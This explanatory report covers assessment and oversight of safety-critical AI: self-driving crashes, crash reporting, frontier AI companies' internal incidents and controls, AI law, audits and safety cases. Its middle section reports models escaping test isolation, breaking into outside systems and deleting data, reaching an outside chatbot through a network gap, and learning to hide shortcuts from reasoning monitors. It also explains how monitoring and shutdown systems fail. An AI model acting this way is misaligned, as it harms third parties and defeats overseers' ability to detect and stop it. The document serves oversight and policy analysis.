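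There is little evidence of how well these changes worked. Uber simulated the crash with its new software and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided hitting Herzberg. But its engineers already knew what had happened, so the simulation is weak evidence of how the car would handle an unfamiliar situation.

Uber also reported that removing the pause had not led to more false alarms, but the cars were driving at no more than 25 mph. The NTSB wrote that the changes "begin to address" the problems and gave no before-and-after comparison of operators' attention. One was possible because the investigators had already measured one operator's glances from video. Uber expected to finish its safety management system by 2024, but in December 2020 it agreed to sell the self-driving unit.

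### When assessors depend on the developer's account

The Tempe investigation was strong partly because investigators could compare records from several sources. They checked the speed and movement figures in the driving data that Uber supplied against Volvo's recorders. The operator said that she had been using the tablet and that her personal phone was in her bag, but the tablet's log and the streaming service's records contradicted her.

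Investigators also visited the site at the same time of night as the crash and found that visibility was considerably better than video from one of Uber's cameras suggests. In the video, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. In a test at the site, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet away.

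Regulators had a harder time after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise met officials the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said the company had shown it video only up to the first stop. Cruise said it had played the whole video.

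A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that staff tried to show the full video but had internet problems, and that they did not mention the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024 Cruise agreed to a $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA, admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and accepted a $500,000 fine.

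The dragging was essential to the assessment because a car may be unable to avoid hitting someone whom another car has thrown into the road, but driving on with her underneath is a separate failure. An assessor can depend less on the developer's account by getting the original recordings and sensor logs directly, before the two discuss the crash.

### Rules and investigations since Tempe

When Herzberg died, Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test with an operator in the car. It required a written statement only for cars with nobody inside, so Uber did not have to submit one. Pennsylvania introduced an application process four months after the crash. All six companies that applied had to provide more information before the state approved them, which suggests that officials read the applications critically.

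The NTSB wanted NHTSA to require safety plans from everyone testing such cars and to evaluate those plans. Since June 2021, NHTSA has instead required certain manufacturers and operators to report some crashes involving automated driving or partial automation, under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which it revised in 2025. In May 2026 NHTSA announced that it would seek approval to collect the reports for another three years.

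The reports can show patterns of failure. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, analysed 1,493 crashes in which an automated driving system had been active within the previous 30 seconds. But crash counts alone do not give a crash rate. Espeland (2026), in a similar analysis for the same agency, *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, cautions that the statistics are descriptive and do not support claims about safety.

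Outsiders also see only part of each report. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much the public can learn from the redacted records. A system can be active during a crash without causing it. In another fatal Tesla crash, the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode the automation, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Without such details, a reader could not tell this kind of case from a software failure.

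In May 2026, reports of 16 crashes led NHTSA to investigate Avride, a company testing self-driving cars in Texas. One of the crashes caused a minor injury. All 16 cars had a safety monitor in the driver's seat, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. The reports do not include crashes that the monitors prevented, so they do not show that the monitors were useless.

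In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles to update their software. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the old software could make inaccurate sideways movements "with high confidence". An alarm that sounds only when the software is uncertain would not warn the safety monitor of such a movement. Avride said that its incidents per mile had steadily fallen, but an outsider would need the mileage and a consistent definition of an incident to check this.

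A recall does not prove that the problem is fixed. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, updated its software in November 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it was reviewing had happened after the update. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations itself, and its records are valuable because they don't depend on Waymo noticing or reporting its own mistakes.

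Tesla began commercial service with the Cybercab in September 2026. The car has no steering wheel or brake pedal, so a passenger cannot take over as Uber's operator was supposed to. American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. On the day the service began, NHTSA opened an audit (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026) of the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification, including Tesla's decisions that some standards did not apply.

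European regulators can do more of their own testing. Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that newer EU rules require automated cars to perform safely across a range of conditions, and that authorities can retest production vehicles against them. The manufacturer does not know every test in advance, so it has less opportunity to tune the car to pass. But these retests cover vehicles already on the market, and an experimental car like Uber's can kill someone before it is ever sold.

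## AI companies' use and testing of unreleased models

OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) train the most capable AI models and hold nearly all the evidence about them, including the training data, the code and the numbers that make up each finished model. Investigators had to combine records from several companies to learn why Uber's test car hit a pedestrian, but these AI companies mostly don't depend on suppliers for this kind of information. Their failures in 2026 are useful evidence of which problems remain when an organisation has full access to its AI.

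Many of these models work as agents. Someone gives the agent a goal, and it takes a long series of actions on a computer, such as running programs, editing files and sending messages, without a person approving each one. An agent can do damage as soon as it has access to a computer, well before the company releases it.

### Why a model matters before release

OpenAI's staff use new models for ordinary work before the public gets them. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), these models can access the internet, internal messages, source code and computing infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a big change in risk because the model then acts directly on the systems the company uses to develop and run its products.

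Staff use can also reveal faults that tests have missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on one problem for a very long time. In one internal evaluation, the model's instructions were to post its results only to an internal message channel, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on required participants to submit their results to a public website. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access, then submitted its results to the website.

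Earlier models had given up at the same barrier without getting out, which made it look stronger than it was. OpenAI's evaluations before staff use had not revealed the problem. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions, and then restored limited access.

To check the new monitor, OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour and missed only low-severity cases, but it gives no counts. One case it rated as low-severity was a command that would have shut down every program the model was allowed to stop on the machine, but timed out before it ran. A different assessor might have given more weight to what the command would have done.

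Tests can also affect people outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with some safeguards reduced. The models escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so a safety check required only before release would not have covered it.

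There are no reports that these episodes injured anyone. But an agent that enters the wrong system could interfere with something people's safety depends on. In June, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026).

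### How OpenAI controls each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out the company's practices after these incidents. As 日本時事新聞 reports, OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments for training and testing | Isolation and monitoring |
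| Internal deployment | Employees' ordinary work, outside isolation | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Products for the public and organisations | Alignment, automatic filters and investigation after the fact |

Alignment means making a model behave as its developers intend. OpenAI says it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so at that stage it relies mainly on isolating and monitoring models. OpenAI cannot isolate a model in the same way once employees need it to work with their files and messages.

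An internal safety advisory group may examine the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees those decisions. The reviewers are separate from the team that trained the model but belong to the same organisation. An outsider would want to know how often a review has delayed or prevented a move to the next stage.

OpenAI now trains its most capable models without a live internet connection. It limits what each program can access, separates programs from the computers they run on, and blocks the whole cluster from the internet. It then has its strongest models try to break out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, reports that these tests found escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. Fixing these weaknesses makes the isolation stronger, but the next model may be better at finding gaps than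 the models that did the testing.

OpenAI had also been monitoring too little. It concentrated on staff use and the training of its most capable models, which it considered the riskiest activities, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI announced wider coverage in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026). Simple detectors continuously check the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more compute. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all research use of its most capable models and all staff use in which a model has tools.

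In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Researchers would presumably like to use that computing power for other work, so a company under commercial pressure has a reason to reduce coverage, and someone should check regularly that it has not.

### An alarm that did not stop the run

On 20 September, an agent in training used a gap in OpenAI's network controls to send questions to an outside chatbot. The new monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually, as TechSpot reports.

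The agent could therefore have kept going for up to

15 + 3 + 150 = 168 minutes

or nearly three hours. In August, OpenAI had announced that for its highest-priority alerts, staff should pause the activity if they could not rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. If this alert belonged in that category, staff took about five times as long as the rule allowed. The monitor had worked well, and the failure lay in the response to it.

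OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It added blocks in two independent layers of the network, so that a single mistake could no longer open a path to the internet. It also decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a fresh run instead.

OpenAI has since introduced a central system for tracking and stopping research work. The company's *Control Room* states that this system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher has not built a stop function into a program. The models' output also stops if the central system fails.

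If staff had used such a system as soon as they acknowledged the September alert, the agent would have run for less than 20 minutes. But the 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to intervene, so a fast switch makes little difference if staff spend two hours discussing an alert. OpenAI says it now stops a run automatically when the monitor detects internet access. An outsider could test this by planting a harmless violation without warning the staff on duty and measuring how long the model takes to stop.

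Written risk reports are another way to expose such gaps. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any further reinforcement learning on its most capable models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. OpenAI says it is working towards full safety cases. Even a much simpler document could be useful if it had to list each control with the date and result of its last test. Such a document, written before the September run, would have had to cite a test of the automatic shutdown or state that there had been none.

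### Four Anthropic tests that reached real systems

OpenAI disclosed the July break-out on 21 July. Anthropic then reviewed the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations without permission. Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

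In all four, the model's task was to retrieve a piece of secret information from a fictional target. The instructions told it that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's own assessment describes what followed:

- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library used by programmers. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then got into a security company's database.
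- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It copied user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts, but stopped when it concluded that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

The same outside partner had built all four tests. Anthropic had full access to its models, but the problem was a setting in the partner's test environment. Supplier opacity can therefore affect even a developer that builds its own models, if other companies test them. Anthropic could have found the open connection by checking the environment before each test. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the environment's configuration.

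There was plenty of time to intervene. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live, but generally it only ran automated reviews on a sample of the records afterwards. Its first search for incidents covered about 141,000 records, of which six runs belonged to the three incidents it found. If the company had checked a random 1% of those records, its chance of including at least one of the six would have been

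1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.06

or 6%. Sampling can be a good way to estimate how often a common fault occurs, but it will usually miss a few dangerous runs among many ordinary ones.

The first search also overlooked some records and missed the fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering material for an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, using simple signs of internet access to select 9.2 million for Claude to read. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That result is reassuring, although Claude could overlook in a record the same kinds of misbehaviour that it fails to avoid in a test.

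In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that their surroundings were simulated. In September, after learning more, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly. They had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had been willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. The company said it should have been more careful about inferring what Claude believed from what it wrote.

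Full access allowed researchers to carry out the second analysis, in which they restarted Mythos 5 from points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the outside systems were real hardly changed the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Even with access to the training data and the model's internal workings, Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning.

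Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed behaviour as severe as that in the Mythos 5 incident. The company had never tried an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted limits. In a new test based on the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models seem safer, but Anthropic is cautious about the comparison because the test was a simulation and the models described it as one before acting.

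Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and changed the rules for resuming them. The tests should now have no internet access by default, and the tester should verify this before every evaluation. The tester should also confirm that the task has a solution, since a model facing an impossible task may look for a solution outside the exercise. The instructions should list the systems the model may access and forbid it to use the internet, rather than only state that it has no connection. A monitor should watch each run continuously and end it if it exceeds its limits.

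Anthropic asked every outside organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices. Anthropic or an auditor would still need to inspect the organisations' environments to confirm compliance.

The company also had trouble acting on warnings about its training. In April, it stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them as broken, misconfigured or possible to cheat on. It put them back only after fixing them. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed correct automated warnings as false alarms, which left faulty tasks in training for longer. Anthropic suspects that such tasks contributed to the four incidents, in which case dismissing a warning months earlier was part of the cause.

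### A training error at Google

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and companies monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. A model that writes that it will fake a result is easier to catch than one that fakes it without comment. But developers can make this text unreliable by using it in training. If training penalises a model for mentioning a shortcut, the model can score better by taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

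Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which the model's written reasoning, as well as its answers, mistakenly affected the penalty for shortcuts. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with taking shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

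A rough calculation shows how this could mislead someone relying on the reasoning. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the 26% increase applies to the shortcuts themselves.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The model would be taking more shortcuts than before, and four times as many without mentioning them. Yet a monitor that counted only the shortcuts mentioned would report an improvement of about 10%, and one that counted suspicious words would report 61%.

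Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning. The model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the drop. The run was small and did not produce any model that Google released, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. But the mistake is easy to make, and Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on the written reasoning in a fraction of its runs.

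A model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor even without such an error. Anthropic found that a new monitor that reads the reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research by Anthropic and others that found written reasoning does not always reflect a model's motives or goals. OpenAI said it designs its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

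Companies should therefore also check what a model did, for example by having someone inspect a sample of its solutions and file changes. Hospitals face a similar limit when they monitor a medical model's inputs but not patient outcomes. Anyone reviewing an AI company's monitoring results should ask whether the company used the same signal in training. If so, an improvement may have come from changing the signal alone.

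### Internal use under European and Californian law

The EU's AI Act only partly covers internal use. Its duties for general-purpose models apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses this phrase for trials that a company plans outside the laboratory, so the phrase probably does not cover a test that reached the internet by mistake.

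Under the Act's recitals, which explain its articles but are not binding by themselves, a company that builds its own model into a product or service should normally treat the model as placed on the market. It need not do so if it uses the model purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. An unreleased model that summarises staff meetings seems to fall outside the rules. A model that writes much of the code for a public chatbot is harder to classify, because the Act does not define "essential".

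Once a company puts one of the most powerful models on the market, it must also assess serious risks from the model's development. This duty can cover events before release, but it does little about research models that the company never intends to sell, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. This requirement and the law's other main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in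 damage.

These companies must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The summaries are not public, and the law does not require an independent auditor to check them.

SB 53 also requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, covering certain events that injure or kill someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to defeat controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Anthropic's four incidents would probably not qualify, since nobody reported an injury and the company found no attempt at concealment. It is less clear whether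 OpenAI's September incident would qualify, because that depends on whether exploiting a gap in network controls counts as deception and how much it increased the risk of catastrophe.

The computing threshold creates another gap, since a developer could train a dangerous model efficiently enough to stay below it. A company can voluntarily go further than the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties, while its separate Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal computing thresholds. But OpenAI can change its voluntary rules, and a regulator may not be able to enforce them.

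### Proposals for outside assessment

One option is to require companies to report more fully on internal use, describing which unreleased models their staff use, what those models can access, what could go wrong and which controls they rely on. Anthropic already publishes risk reports that cover its monitoring of internal agents. Such reports let outsiders examine the company's reasoning, but the company chooses what to include. A report written before July could have accurately described Anthropic's isolated test environments without mentioning that Anthropic did not check its partner's environments.

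A fixed list of disclosures would give companies less choice about what to publish. It could require every company to report the same facts, such as the share of model activity it monitors, the time from the first violation to the stop in each incident, the date of its last shutdown drill and the number of outside organisations testing its unreleased models. Readers could then compare companies and notice missing answers. But a company can answer every question and still have a problem the list doesn't cover. Before 2026, for example, few people would have asked whether a test's instructions said there was no internet connection or told the model not to use one.

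Third-party audits would let outsiders check an AI company's claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, which differ in how thoroughly auditors can verify those claims. The lowest level is a time-limited audit. At the highest, auditors verify continuously, using methods designed to work even if the company tries to deceive them. The levels are useful because "audited" could otherwise describe anything from a week of reading documents to months of unrestricted access.

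A stronger version places assessors inside the company. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that this allows deeper and more flexible assessment of risks that depend on internal systems and practices. An assessor inside OpenAI in September could have asked why a run was still going an hour after the alert, whereas a visiting auditor would have had to work out the reason from logs. However, assessors who spend months with a team may come to share its assumptions, and they need the company's goodwill to stay.

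Anthropic's agreement with METR has some of these features. METR gets wide access to records, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also published reports on OpenAI's July break-in. These investigations show that companies can give outsiders deep access when they want to. But both followed a public embarrassment, and a company with no known incident has less reason to give outsiders such access.

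| Proposal | What outsiders would learn | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Report on internal use | How the company judges its own risks | Problems that the company overlooks or leaves out |
| Fixed disclosure list | Comparable facts about every company | Problems not on the list, and false answers |
| Time-limited audit | Whether records support the company's claims | Events after the visit |
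| Embedded assessment | How controls and staff work from day to day | Assumptions that the assessors come to share |

The proposals work best together because an auditor can use the disclosure list to decide what to verify, and a company that expects an audit has a reason to fill in the list truthfully.

Governments have so far moved carefully. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in October that risks now emerge earlier, during development. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI said it wanted to help develop best practice that could later inform formal standards, not to impose requirements. OpenAI has called for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment and to support independent assessments. Evaluation before deployment would help a model's future users, but to address what happened in July, it would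 need to start much earlier and include models that are not for sale.

### The case against disclosure

Companies have reasonable grounds for keeping some information about unreleased models private. Describing what a model can do may reveal a research advance to competitors, who could then work faster and take more risks to catch up. Audits can reduce this problem, because a company can show confidential details to an auditor and publish only the conclusions. The public then has to trust the auditor, which is harder if the company chooses and pays the auditor.

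Security is a stronger objection to disclosure in some cases. If OpenAI had published the gap in its network controls while its models were still running, the disclosure could have helped attackers or other agents exploit it. That risk justifies delaying technical details until the company has fixed the fault, but not withholding the fact of an incident from a regulator or from the organisation whose systems a model has entered. Anthropic notified the affected parties and later released the record of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could study it.

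Disclosure also takes work. Searching 481 million records is expensive, and the people who write reports for regulators may be the ones who should be fixing the controls. A revenue threshold like SB 53's protects small developers from the heaviest duties. For the largest companies, much of the cost is for logs and monitoring that they need anyway to notice when a model misbehaves. Reporting the results should add little by comparison, though the cost could grow if every country or state required a different format.

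Disclosure can also hurt the companies that look hardest for problems. OpenAI's July break-in led to a Senate investigation, according to TechSpot. A company that reviewed only a small sample of its records might find nothing and appear safer. Companies should have to report how much they searched along with what they found, because finding no incidents in 1% of a company's records is much weaker evidence of safety than finding none in all of them.

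Any OpenAI employee can propose an incident for publication. If staff disagree, the company's safety advisory group decides, so the company still controls whether and when an incident is published. Australian authorities learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had bypassed restrictions on the Medicare portal in June. Until then, they had no reason to check what the agent had done or whether another could get in the same way.

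Disclosing incidents promptly can also help competitors find their own failures. Anthropic reported its first three incidents nine days after OpenAI disclosed its break-in, and the search that followed uncovered one that had gone unnoticed since January.

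## How outsiders audit and certify machine learning

A hospital, factory or oil company that builds a model can pay an outside body to audit it and, if the model passes, to certify it. TÜV Austria, a company that inspects and certifies technical systems, developed one of the first such schemes for machine learning with Johannes Kepler University Linz. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021) sets out the original version. In *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (2025), Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues describe the second edition and the mistakes auditors have found. Several of these researchers work for TÜV Austria or for a joint venture that markets its audits, so they have an interest in the scheme's success.

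### What the auditor asks for

The auditors work from a catalogue that lists requirements and the proof each one needs. The 2021 edition had about 200 requirements, covering secure software development, the data and the model, and ethics and data protection.

How many requirements apply depends on the harm a failure could cause. At level 1, nobody could get hurt. At level 2, people could suffer limited, temporary harm. At level 3, someone could die or suffer lifelong injury, and at level 4, many people could. In 2021 TÜV Austria certified only levels 1 and 2, so it would have turned away many of the safety-relevant models that most need checking. It has also limited the certificate to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer.

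The company first compares its work with the catalogue and then agrees with the auditors on what they will certify. The auditors read the documentation and interview the people responsible for each process. They also inspect technical records, including meeting logs, test reports, measurement results and the documentation of the monitoring programme. The whole process takes three to four months, according to TÜV Austria. Under the 2021 rules, a certificate lasts three years, with a further audit every year and after any major change.

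A company that fails any critical requirement gets no certificate. For example, the test data must represent the intended use, the developers must not have used that data while building the model, and the model must reach its minimum performance on it. From level 2, the model must also pass a field test on entirely new data under safe but realistic conditions.

Audited companies see the requirements but not the auditors' full notes on how to check them. This makes it harder for companies to prepare evidence just for the audit, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how strict the auditors are.

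Another catalogue, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covers six dimensions of trustworthiness but leaves code quality and hardware security to existing assessments. Anyone relying on an assessment should therefore find out which catalogue the assessor used.

### Turning the intended use into a test

Suppose a company builds a model that analyzes sound from microphones along a gas plant's pipes and raises an alarm when it detects a leak. (The company and all its figures are invented.) The statement "our model detects leaks" is too vague to test, because it doesn't specify which leaks, where, or how many the model may miss.

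*Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), by the scheme's developers, proposes making such a statement testable by defining where the model will work, setting a minimum performance based on the risks, and running a statistical test on independent random samples.

In the second edition of the catalogue, the definition has three parts. For the leak detector, they could be:

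- Intended use and conditions: outdoor gas pipes at this plant, in any weather, while the plant is running.
- Technical requirements: the type of microphone, its distance from the pipe and the quality of the recording.
- Sampling: the tester picks pipe sections, times and leak sizes at random, and releases a non-flammable gas mixture through a small valve.

The sampling rule matters because the mix of test cases affects the score. For example, the pedestrian detector that did worse at night would score lower if more of the test cases were at night. Schweighofer and colleagues point out that a tester can pick cases at random, which reflects normal operation, or take equal numbers from each group, which gives rare cases more weight.

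People can still read a written definition differently. One tester might think "any weather" includes hail, and another might not. Schweighofer and colleagues interpret the definition as an average informed user would, a standard they borrow from product liability law.

The company then sets a minimum performance level. Suppose the risk analysis shows that the model must detect at least 90% of leaks within a minute. A result slightly above 90% could be luck, so the auditor calculates how often a model with a true rate of exactly 90% would do at least as well. The white paper includes this calculation for two tests.

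| Test cases | Correct | Score | Chance of doing this well with a true rate of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94 | 94% | 11.7% |
| 200 | 188 | 94% | 3.2% |

Auditors commonly accept a chance of up to 5%, so the model fails with 94 out of 100 and passes with 188 out of 200, although both scores are 94%.

### What auditors found

Many of the mistakes listed by Schweighofer and colleagues make a model look better than it is. Some companies put images from the same video into both the training and the test data, so the model could recognise scenes from its training data. Others processed all their data together before splitting it, which lets information about the test cases influence training.

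Researchers made a similar mistake in a well-known study of chest X-rays. They randomly split 112,120 images of 30,805 patients, so many patients had images on both sides of the split. When they later kept each patient's images on one side, the model's performance dropped.

Other companies had tested the wrong conditions. One had trained and tested a system only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, although it was meant for use across Europe. Another had simulated certain operating conditions with image filters instead of photographing them. The leak detector's developers would make the same mistake if they added recorded rain to dry-weather recordings, because real rain also changes how the microphones respond.

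Some companies found signs of systematic weaknesses when they analysed unusual cases, but ignored them because the overall score seemed good enough. Others kept no record of when the system had switched to its fallback, so they could not trace the errors that caused the switch.

The white paper shows which mistakes to look for but not how common each one is. Auditors can also miss these mistakes. According to the 2021 paper, wrong splits are hard to detect in very large data sets, so auditors assessed the splits qualitatively.

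### A safety case for the leak detector

A checklist is good at catching mistakes that others have made. It is quick to apply, and different assessors should get similar results. But a company can satisfy every item and still have a dangerous model if the danger is specific to its plant. In a safety case, the company has to argue that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The assessor then looks for weak evidence and gaps in the argument.

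The main claim for the leak detector could be that adding it to the plant's gas detectors and foot patrols makes leaks less likely to go unnoticed. Three sub-claims support this claim.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Data: the recordings represent the plant | A log of recordings by pipe section, season and operating state, with no recording session in both training and test data | The company has recorded only three real leaks |
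| Performance: the model detects at least 90% of leaks within a minute | 188 of 200 random test releases detected, in a test run by someone outside the team | Gas from a clean valve may sound different from gas escaping through a crack |
| Monitoring: staff notice within a day if the model stops working | Results of unannounced test releases, alarm logs and repair records | Staff may find out when a test release is due |

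The strongest doubt is that all three sub-claims could be true and the main claim false. Suppose the gas detectors catch 85% of leaks in time and patrols find two-thirds of the rest, so 5% go unnoticed. The company installs the model and, trusting its 90% score, stops the patrols. If the model catches 90% of the leaks that the gas detectors miss, only 1.5% now go unnoticed. But the model may do much worse on those leaks, for example because wind both disperses the gas and drowns out the sound. If it catches only 40% of them, the share that goes unnoticed is

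0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09

or 9%, nearly twice as many as before. The model could still score 90% overall by catching almost all the leaks that the gas detectors also catch.

A general checklist would probably not reveal this, because it depends on what else protects the plant. The company could check this by recording which of the 200 test releases the gas detectors missed and calculating the model's score on those. It should keep the patrols until then.

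### What Britain's nuclear regulator expects

Safety cases are standard in the British nuclear industry. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets goals instead of prescribing methods, and a company must show that it has reduced risks to "as low as reasonably practicable". This standard requires further precautions unless their cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

The company must first justify using AI at all. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a report by the safety consultancy Adelard for ONR, notes that under the regulator's principles, designers should avoid complexity in safety systems. The safety case would therefore have to explain why a simpler method could not do the job. For the leak detector, the obvious alternative is an alarm that sounds when the noise near a pipe exceeds a fixed level.

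The case for a computer-based system has two parts, or "legs". One shows that the developers worked to a high standard throughout. The other consists of independent checks on whether the finished system is fit for purpose. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) explains why AI weakens both. Good development practice for AI is still changing, and because models are opaque, even developers who follow it cannot remove faults one by one. Independent testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and with many models, success on two similar inputs does not guarantee success on an input between them.

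Adelard recommends assessing the whole system around the model, including what happens when the model fails. Its *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) rates the risk by how much a failure would affect safety and how easily someone would notice it. It is easy to notice when a broken microphone produces no signal, but much harder to notice when a model confidently reports "no leak" while gas is escaping, so the company would need stronger evidence or more backup for the model.

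A 2026 research report for ONR found that research had not yet identified suitable ways to assure AI whose failure would have serious consequences. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) summarises that finding but adds that there are now signs a suitable system design could make an adequate case possible for some applications. In the sandbox, regulators and nuclear companies discussed two proposed uses of models that interpret images and found no fundamental reason why the designs would be incompatible with existing rules.

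That result is encouraging but limited. In some of the cases, safety did not depend heavily on the AI because other steps in the work would have partly compensated for the model's errors. ONR also states that the report is not a formal regulatory position.

Much of the experience so far comes from mock cases. According to ONR, Adelard produced parts of one for an earlier pilot. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that an international project prepared one for real-time monitoring of nuclear plants. Such exercises can show what evidence a company would need, but not whether a real company could produce it.

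### Four questions about any practice

An assessor who wants to know whether a practice such as monitoring works can ask four questions, each of which needs different evidence.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the practice exist on paper? | A plan that states what staff check, how often, and who must act |
| Do staff carry it out? | Dated records that match the plan, and interviews with the people who do the work |
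| Does it detect problems? | The share of known faults that staff find without advance warning |
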